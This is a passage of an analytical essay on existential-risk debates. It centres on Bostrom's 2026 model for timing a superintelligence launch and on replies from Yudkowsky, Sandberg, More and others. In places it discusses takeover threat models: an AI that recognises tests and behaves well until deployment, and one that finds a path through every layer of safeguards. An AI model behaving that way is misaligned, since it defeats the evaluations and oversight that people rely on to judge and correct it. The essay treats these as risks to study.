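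That last objection depends on what counts as "drastic". If losing 90 percent of what is possible is drastic, Bostrom's definition covers most of what MacAskill wants people to work on. But then existential catastrophe is much likelier than the 20 percent in MacAskill's calculation, and people who work only on extinction and AI takeover leave out most of that risk. If a 90 percent loss is not drastic, the definition does not cover it and the standard reply to More and Fuller fails. Forethought uses a far lower threshold, counting a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero.

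Another reader made a more practical case for Maxipok, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent. MacAskill partly avoids this difficulty because he does not propose an ideal society and thinks that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He wants to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, different moral views can flourish and people can still choose among many futures. An authoritarian government might still reject that goal.

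Keeping those choices open may require going more slowly. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists possible measures, including a temporary ban on settling space and international limits on AI, which would delay human-level systems and give people more time to deliberate. The fear here is that humanity will lose its best opportunities through haste, while More fears it will lose them because of regulators.

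### Whose idea of humanity's potential?

Fuller had found Bostrom's concept of existential risk "un-transhumanist". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make the opposite complaint, that the concept has transhumanism built into it. Bostrom measures humanity's potential against technological maturity, so by his definition it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but made no major technological progress. That puts such a future in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone, which Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find unintuitive.

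Although two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* put these two close together in value. Ten billion people on Earth are one ten-trillionth of even his cautious estimate of how many could live in the supercluster at once. If value is proportional to the number of happy people, the sustainable Earth is worth almost nothing compared with what was possible. By Forethought's cut-off, it would even count as a failure to survive. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore applies to MacAskill's argument at least as strongly as to Bostrom's.

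They trace the definition to a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of well-being and so favours creating more happy people; and strong longtermism, on which effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people today. To show how unusual these views are, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men, and another in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists. The first survey does not fully support their conclusion, because it shows who joins a transhumanist organisation, not how many other people would like to live longer or think more clearly. They admit that nobody knows how much of transhumanism the wider public would accept, and that a rare view can be correct. But they argue that a small group should not decide,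 on the strength of its own values, which risks everyone else takes.

Ord tried to make the definition more neutral by referring to humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first, then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it consists of. For example, transhumanists see a risk in slowing technology down, while others think the risk is speeding it up. *Endgame Philosophy* makes a related point about genocide, whose perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth. This sounds like a permanent loss of human potential, yet Bostrom does not treat it as one.

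Cremer and Kemp want to separate research on what could kill people from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which societies are worth having. This separation is sensible for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but less helpful in a case like the world government, where people must weigh survival against something else. Cremer and Kemp accept that judging such measures requires some debate about values, and they want the public to take part.

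They also think techno-utopian assumptions distort policy. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, but his book *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned human-level AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) repeats much of their criticism and adds that institutes close to technology companies help the industry spread speculation about AI. But the assumptions don't necessarily lead to the policy Ord recommends, since Yudkowsky shares many of the same hopes and wants a ban.

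Delay would still cause some harm even if we gave up the techno-utopian idea of potential. Giving it up would greatly weaken MacAskill's estimate of what humanity stands to lose, because much of that estimate depends on futures far beyond a common-sense utopia. But it would weaken More's argument much less, because people who have no interest in becoming posthuman still want to be cured of cancer.

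## 2026: Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He calculates how to balance their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe against their risk of dying before AI can help them, a question he had left open in *Astronomical Waste*. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether people live in a computer simulation.

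### Roulette or surgery

Some opponents of the race to superintelligence compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who never build superintelligence will still grow old and die. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal attack. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Waiting may make sense if a better surgeon might soon be available.

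The analogy explains why refusing superintelligence does harm and why a delay might still be worthwhile. But it fits an 85-year-old much better than the average person in the model, who has 40 years left. Critics who care about consent also reject the comparison because the patient risks only his own life.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy without it at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would still die, in accidents for example, but they would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

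Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, people now alive would gain from any launch with a risk below 97 percent. The figure is so high because a successful launch multiplies remaining life by 35. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise to 67 percent.

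At the break-even risk of 97 percent, people gain nothing on average, so no one should aim for it. The figure also matters only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. In practice, a laboratory could wait and make its system safer.

### How long to wait

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom adds three quantities to the model:

- *m*₀, the yearly rate at which people die before the launch, is 1/40, or 2.5 percent;
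- *m*₁, the rate after a successful launch, is 1/1400, or about 0.07 percent;
- the catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year as safety work advances.

If *g* is 10 percent, for instance, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after a year and 40.5 percent after two. Written as continuous decay, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The expected remaining life of a person alive today is then

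*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The wait that makes *E*(*t*) as large as possible is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

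or zero if this is negative.

With *g* at 10 percent, *r* is about 0.105 and (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) is about 5.37. The answer then depends only on the starting risk:

- at 5 percent, 0.05 × 5.37 ≈ 0.27, whose logarithm is negative, so humanity should launch at once;
- at 20 percent, 0.20 × 5.37 ≈ 1.07, and *t*\* is about 0.67 years, or eight months;
- at 50 percent, 0.50 × 5.37 ≈ 2.68, and *t*\* is about 9.4 years.

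Whenever waiting is worthwhile in this example, the launch takes place at the same level of risk, which is

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) ≈ 0.19.

In Bostrom's model, a system that starts with a 50 percent risk and one that starts with a 99 percent risk should both be launched when the risk falls to about 19 percent. The more dangerous system takes longer to get there, nearly 16 years instead of 9.4. At 19 percent, another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, which would reduce the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by almost exactly as much.

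The launch risk depends heavily on the speed of safety work. The waiting times below come from Bostrom's results, and the launch risks follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
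| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the published table also gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

In the model, the optimal wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify one. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the optimal choice is to launch immediately even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, because most people now alive would die before the danger fell much further. This result, the model's most disturbing, follows directly from excluding people born later.

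### The same calculation for humanity as a whole

Bostrom credits an even simpler timing model to Binder, who published it in 2021. It compares the risk from superintelligence with the risks that accumulate while humanity waits, such as engineered viruses or nuclear war. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as that year's other dangers would lower the chance that humanity survives to launch.

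If the yearly risk from those other dangers is a constant *x*, humanity should launch when the risk from AI falls to *x* / (*x* + *r*). This is nearly the same formula as Bostrom's, but *x* is now the chance that something else destroys humanity, rather than the chance that one person dies. Suppose *x* is 0.1 percent and safety work again reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. Humanity should then wait until that risk falls to about 0.9 percent, which takes nearly 38 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. Bostrom's model recommends waiting 9.4 years with the same starting risk and rate of progress.

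Most of that gap comes from what counts as a loss while waiting. If a generation dies of old age and leaves children behind, their deaths do not reduce humanity's chance of a good future on the impersonal view, but they are the main loss from waiting on the person-affecting view.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds discounting, which favors a later launch because it makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is also better than life today, people have a reason to launch sooner. If it is much better, discounting favors an earlier launch instead, because impatient people do not want to put off the improvement.

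The prospect of a better life after launch justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a discount rate of 3 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, launching is never the best choice while the risk is above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be ten thousand times better. When the gain is that large, only the chance of reaching it matters, and above that level of risk, a year of safety work raises the chance by more than a year of waiting lowers it.

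He then allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics, so that each additional year adds a little less value. The effects, again with safety progress of 10 percent a year, are as follows:

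| Assumptions | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both of these, and caution | Now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The results change less than one might expect, partly because this form of caution is mild. A person with these preferences would refuse a fair coin flip between death and twice their remaining life, but would accept the bet if the chance of winning were just above 60 percent. Without discounting, they would also accept a 93 percent risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years instead of 40. Many people would refuse both bets. Estimates from health surveys can't settle whether refusing would be a mistake, because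 that is a question about values and the people surveyed were thinking about lives of ordinary length.

### Money runs out of value faster than years do

Economists had already asked how much risk AI's benefits would justify, and their answers depended much more on attitudes to risk. *The AI Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), models a society choosing how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also makes people live longer, the total risk worth accepting is much higher.

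A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and AI makes everyone 55 times richer. If the value of a year rises with the logarithm of income, a case mentioned in Markus' Academy's (2023) summary of a lecture by Jones, the extra money adds 4 units, making each year worth 10. People would then gain from AI even if it carried a one-off risk of death of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent.

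Now suppose the value of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. This function also gives 6 units at today's income, but it curves more sharply, and no increase in income can add more than one unit. The acceptable risk is about 14 percent, and making people even richer hardly raises it. But if AI also doubled how long people live, they would have twice as many years at almost 7 units each, and the acceptable risk would rise to 57 percent.

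A person who already lives comfortably has little reason to risk their life to become richer, but may have good reason to risk it to live much longer. This helps explain why Bostrom, who is mostly concerned with longevity, tolerates such large risks. Most of his case therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing, and ordinary economic growth could not replace that benefit.

In Jones's model, society cannot wait for AI to become safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include growth from other sources and safety progress during a pause. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code and linked to a corrected version, in which a pause was best in some cases. Bostrom also mentions a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth may improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it is more dangerous at first. Rich societies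 spend more on safety, so faster growth shortens the period in which people have the means to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on prevention.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the model has assumed that a system is ready to launch and that safety work always advances at the same speed. Bostrom's fuller model divides the wait into the time before human-level AI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the actual system, look for ways it fails and use its abilities in their own work. Progress then slows as they finish the easier tasks. One of his scenarios looks like this:

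| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before human-level AI exists | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% |
| Next few years | 5 years | 5% |
| Later | No limit | 2% |

In this scenario, the best pause is about nine months if a launch today would carry a risk of 20 percent, 1.3 years at 50 percent and five years at 95 percent. If society can also choose when to develop the system, it should often do so sooner. At 50 percent, it should, if possible, build human-level AI immediately rather than over five years, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. This is because safety work reduces the risk faster during the first 1.3 years with the finished system than it could beforehand, and an earlier launch saves people who would otherwise have died during development. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow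 to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards human-level AI and be prepared to slow down before they deploy it fully.

The precise lengths of these pauses reflect Bostrom's assumptions more than they reflect AI. Many are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumed the two bursts of progress would end. His advice to hurry also assumes that rushing does not make the system more dangerous. In the example above, if five years of hurried development raised the starting risk from 50 to about 56 percent, the benefit of hurrying would disappear (ignoring discounting and caution). A race between companies could easily raise the risk that much if they cut safety testing or chose a design because it was quick to build.

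The best pause also depends on how dangerous life is during it. If near-human-level AI helped terrorists make new weapons, more people would die during a long pause. Bostrom considers this more likely than a sudden improvement in health, since new medicines need long trials and then must reach billions of people. But if an effective treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence, a longer wait would be less dangerous. In the same scenario, if deaths fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Someone who wanted superintelligence mainly to escape ageing could therefore support both research on ageing and a longer wait.

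#### Letting tests decide

Researchers will learn more about a system as they work on it, so the best plan is often not to fix a launch date in advance. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

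Suppose they know that the risk is either 20 or 80 percent and think both equally likely. If the system passes one test, the 20 percent risk becomes four times as likely as the 80 percent risk, because the safer system passes 80 percent of the time and the riskier one only 20 percent. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, since both systems usually pass.

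Testing lets society launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. Bostrom reports that when human-level AI is five years away and progress before then is 10 percent a year, testing increases the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. When the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. People are better off in both cases because the launch date depends on evidence about the particular system.

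Testing helps only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A dangerous system that recognised tests and behaved well until its launch would pass every time, and the results would make people more confident for no good reason. Bostrom also stresses that testing has little value if the people in charge are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

### Different dates for different people

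The level of risk worth accepting varies widely around the average. In the basic model with safety progress of 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with ten years left would gain from launching at any risk below about 48 percent. A 20-year-old with sixty years left would want to wait until the risk fell to 13 percent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

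Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should launch sooner than his averages suggest. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Family ties make less difference than one might expect, because grandparents' willingness to wait for their grandchildren's sake is partly offset by the grandchildren's willingness to launch sooner for them.

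The argument for priority depends on who receives the benefits. If rejuvenation treatments reached the rich decades before anyone else, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction for a much smaller chance of a long life. Bostrom acknowledges that AI's benefits may be unevenly distributed but does not address this problem in the paper.

When to launch also depends on what makes someone badly off. Someone might think that about seventy years makes a full life, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy and dying at 90 is not. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and society should wait much longer to launch. Bostrom replies that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence could end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining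 year for excellent health.

### Testing the inputs

#### The 1,400 years

The seemingly arbitrary figure of 1,400 years has surprisingly little effect on timing. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk falls to 19 percent. That threshold is still 19 percent if people would live for 10,000 years afterwards, and drops only to 15 percent if they would live for another 200. Timing also changes little if a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of curing ageing and life expectancy otherwise stays at 40 years, because the average is still 176 years.

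The result changes much more if the gain is modest. If a successful launch gives people 60 more years instead of 40, they should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes nearly 20 years. So the argument depends on a fair chance of a very long life, but not on the specific figure of 1,400 years.

The formula also leaves out outcomes worse than death, so the basic model would count a launch that left everyone alive but miserable as a success. Bostrom notes that one could read the catastrophe probability as the expected share of people who die, so the model treats a 10 percent chance of losing everyone the same as the certain loss of one person in ten.

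#### The death rate before launch

A less obvious assumption, that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, matters more. At that rate, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. But Bostrom himself uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the population. The average person can have 40 years left despite this low rate because most deaths come late in life.

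A short wait therefore does much less harm than the model suggests. At today's death rate, and if safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even if it reached 1.2 percent, the wait would be about seven years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, people should still launch at once.

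The same correction lengthens the pause in the fuller model. If human-level AI exists today with a risk of 50 percent, and safety progress follows the later stages of the scenario above, the best pause without discounting increases from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The advice to pause before deployment still holds, but the advice to do so "briefly" is much harder to defend.

The correction also intensifies the conflict between generations. Bostrom based his 1,400-year figure on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties. Their risk of death is already as low as a successful launch would make it, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until it begins to rise.

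#### Safety progress

The basic model assumes that waiting always makes the launch safer, and by a constant proportion. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Researchers might be stuck for ten years and then solve most of the problem in one, or companies might use the time to build more powerful systems that are harder to control. Whether recent systems have become safer, and how quickly, has to be measured because it can't be derived from the model. Someone who expects no progress from a delay would launch at once in most cases, while someone who expects rapid progress would wait until the risk was very low.

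The basic model also treats the speed of safety work as given, although society can choose how much to spend on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the presentation slides for Jones (2025), cites a paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Bostrom's formula suggests that faster safety work could matter more than choosing the best launch date. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, launching at once gives people an expected 700 years, and launching at the best time gives them about 910. If more researchers and better methods raised progress to 50 percent a year, people could expect about 1,230 years, and the wait would be less than half as long.

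#### A single launch

The model has one launch, which either kills everyone or leads to long lives. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might instead come through many gradual advances and deployments, but expects the main considerations to still apply.

If three companies each launched a separate system at a 19 percent risk, and the risks were independent, the chance that all three succeeded would be about 53 percent. Each company should then wait longer, unless the first successful system could prevent dangerous launches by the others. Gradual deployment might also be safer, because people could correct mistakes in weaker systems, and it would provide some of the medical benefits along the way. Both possibilities favor a slower final step, but nobody can say how much slower until the model includes them.

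### How a pause could backfire

Nobody can simply choose the best date, and an attempt to delay AI may have other effects. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- People pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Governments adopt badly designed rules that add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the danger.
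- Developers continue in secret or in less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup.
- Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition between countries.
- Countries that sign an agreement cheat or accuse one another of cheating, which may lead to conflict.
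- The economy goes into recession, and people become pessimistic and fight over limited resources.
- The world remains exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- The authority that enforces the pause makes society more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Some campaigners become violent, and the debate becomes too polarised for careful policy.
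- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A short pause becomes permanent, perhaps without anyone formally deciding that it should.

Bostrom illustrates the last danger with a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each day's decision-makers might likewise prefer to launch a little later. This could happen even if they were perfectly consistent, as long as the people in power were always healthy enough to wait.

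The list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but it isn't an argument against having one. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and several of the dangers could arise without a pause. Countries may compete over AI or hand it to their armed forces anyway. A complete comparison would need a similar list for moving "swiftly", which might include accidents caused by haste and a public backlash after them. He does mention that even a failed campaign might have good effects, such as more money for safety research.

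The risks also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which is long enough for some of the shortest pauses in his results and few of the others. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide ban could close the loopholes, but a strictly enforced one is also the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

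Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he offers his harbor slogan only as a possible practical summary. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The accelerationist label fits the results that favor developing human-level AI sooner than society otherwise would, but it fits the recommended pause before deployment less well, since a company in a close race might not choose to wait even a few months.

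## 2025–2026: The strongest precautionary replies

Bostrom's model takes the danger of launching as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares had argued a few months earlier, in September 2025, that this danger is close to 100 percent. If they are right, the model supports them. If the risk is 99 percent and waiting doesn't reduce it, the best choice under the model is never to launch, because a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth only 14 years, and people have 40 without it. If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth of a percent a year, the best wait would be 58 years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Bostrom largely about how high the risk is, while most of his other critics object to how he reasons from the risk, whatever its size.

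### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow a modern AI instead of designing it. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps it succeed.
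3. Those goals will differ from the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
4. Hardly any such goals would be best served by keeping people alive and free. People use resources, and they might build a rival AI.
5. A system much more intelligent than people would win the conflict, even if nobody can predict how.
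6. Developers get no second attempt, because the first serious failure kills everyone who could have learned from it.

The University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped quotes the book's thesis, which is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The authors can therefore hope for a good superintelligence from a very different method.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that if an AI's goals differ from its developers', they will be incompatible with human survival. Human tastes have drifted far from what evolution rewarded, but most people still eat well and have children. An AI that kept even a little concern for people might spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources.

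The authors' near-certainty also requires every step to be almost certain. If each of the six steps is 95 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 74 percent likely. For the conclusion to be 99 percent likely, each step would have to be about 99.8 percent likely. But 74 percent is still a terrible risk. In Bostrom's basic model, with safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone who started from that figure would wait about 13 years.

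Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company works on automating jobs, reject the book's conclusion but say the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. They complain that it lacks the evidence its title implies.

#### The treaty and the long delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In a debate in January 2026, Yudkowsky described how countries might enforce such a ban. If the United States and China agreed that nobody may build superintelligence and North Korea tried anyway, he said, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons".

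Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at Oxford for many years, thought this less fanciful than it sounds, since treaties do influence governments. But he expected AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes huge plants, while AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

The computer scientist Mark Miller objects to the treaty for another reason. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up in control, which he considers the greatest danger. That could happen if law-abiding laboratories stopped and a secret project succeeded with no rivals to keep it in check.

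During the ban, Yudkowsky and Soares would try to make people more intelligent. Bostrom notes that they suggest having a team of genetically engineered geniuses help humanity through the eventual transition. Yudkowsky explained in the debate that many people start out friendly, and that we can tell whether making them smarter has worked. A young AI that says the right things gives no such assurance about what it will do once it is far more intelligent. He also had some hope for a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads, who could modify one of themselves, study the result and proceed carefully from there.

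This plan would be slow because engineered children might need 25 years to grow up and learn the field. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in that time.

### The debate of January 2026

Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Max More and the futurist Natasha Vita-More held an unmoderated online discussion on 9 January 2026, organised by the Human+ AI Project. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an anonymous summary of the recording. Mindplex published a review by a writer who describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp. The two accounts agree on most of the main exchanges, but the reviewer describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about enhancing human brains, while Stellar Moments quotes him sounding more hopeful.

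More repeated his point that ageing is already killing everyone, and added that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent the development of AI. Yudkowsky said that the participants differed in their predictions, not their values. If launching superintelligence kills everyone, it saves nobody from ageing, and More's argument gives no reason to launch. If the risk is moderate, however, Yudkowsky needs a further argument about how many deaths from ageing a safer launch would justify.

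More also asked why several AIs with different training should all turn against people, when some might settle for a good enough result or make trades. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will seem to you just like an AI with one. Bill Gates wants many different things, he said, but won't give you a billion dollars. This example supports his argument less than he supposes, because Gates has given away billions to help people he will never meet. A few of Gates's goals concern other people, and More and Yudkowsky disagree about whether any of an AI's goals would.

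#### Layers of imperfect safeguards

Sandberg accepted that nobody could prove a complicated AI perfectly safe. He proposed the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most failures. If four independent layers each miss one dangerous failure in ten, only one in 10,000 gets through all four.

Yudkowsky replied that his book's title does not say AI might possibly kill you. Sandberg conceded that the "Swiss cheese" of layered safeguards would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could add enough layers. That is difficult because even if each dangerous failure had only a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through every layer, at least one of 10,000 such failures would probably get through, as in the gambling calculation that Taleb and colleagues used. The layers may not be independent either, since an AI that understood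 them all could look for one way through every layer.

One possible layer is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI. Yudkowsky compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter. Layered safeguards are therefore more promising for today's systems, and for accidents that people survive, than for a superintelligence that is trying to defeat those safeguards.

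Sandberg distinguished dangers that need central control, such as nuclear weapons, from those that antivirus companies and friendly hackers contain, such as computer viruses. He thought AI might fall in between. Yudkowsky warned that the intelligence needed to destroy the world drops by one IQ point every 18 months. The counterproposal was a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. This system resembles the shield that Joy rejected in 2000, and it would work better against human attackers than against a superintelligence that had learned how the defences worked.

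#### Possibility and inevitability

In its summary of the case against Yudkowsky, the Human+ AI Project says that metaphors such as the paperclip maximiser "collapse possibility into inevitability" and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats the paperclip story as a forecast. But an AI that had escaped human control would no longer be subject to that oversight, so the critics need to show that human oversight would work on systems more intelligent than the overseers.

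Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences AIs express and to treat alignment as a relationship between two parties. She observed that the four speakers were good people who had known one another for decades and still were not aligned. Their disagreements were safe partly because they were roughly equal in power, so none of them could overpower the other three.

### Replies to Bostrom's model

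Bostrom published his paper on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and answered many of the comments himself. Some replies require much larger assumptions than others. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

| Reply | What it assumes beyond Bostrom's premises |
|---|---|
| A break-even risk is not an acceptable risk | Nothing |
| People will quote the paper as policy | Influential readers will ignore its disclaimers |
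| Delay postpones most of the opportunity | Waiting makes AI safer, and the delay ends |
| People want more than long lives | Their other wishes count too |
| Nobody has asked for humanity's consent | People have a right to a say in what may kill them |
| The model leaves out future people | It matters whether people who do not yet exist ever live |

#### Break-even and acceptable risks

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent. A commenter pointed out that, by the same calculation, it would be just as good if 97 percent of people died for certain and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find that outcome horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

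Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk level at which life expectancy stops rising, and his later models add other considerations. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress, and noted that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

He is right about the 97 percent, but the commenter answered that the same comparison applies to the risks his models do recommend accepting. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, launching is optimal under the basic model when the risk reaches 32 percent. In expected deaths, that equals killing over 2.5 billion people. Anyone who rejects this launch has to say what the model leaves out, which requires one of the more demanding replies.

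#### The paper as policy

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would take away a vague sense that acceleration was desirable and, when challenged, retreat to the technically correct calculation. Bostrom called this plausible, but said it was true of much of his writing and that he had no comparative advantage as an "on message" communicator. Another commenter replied that Bostrom knew plenty of people who would have helped him with the wording.

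Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is adopting only the person-affecting view a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the other analysis for a future that may not come. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery in his conclusion without adding that the comparison depends on a particular moral view. Bostrom pointed to the words "for Existing People" in his title. Habryka replied that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title what the paper excludes.

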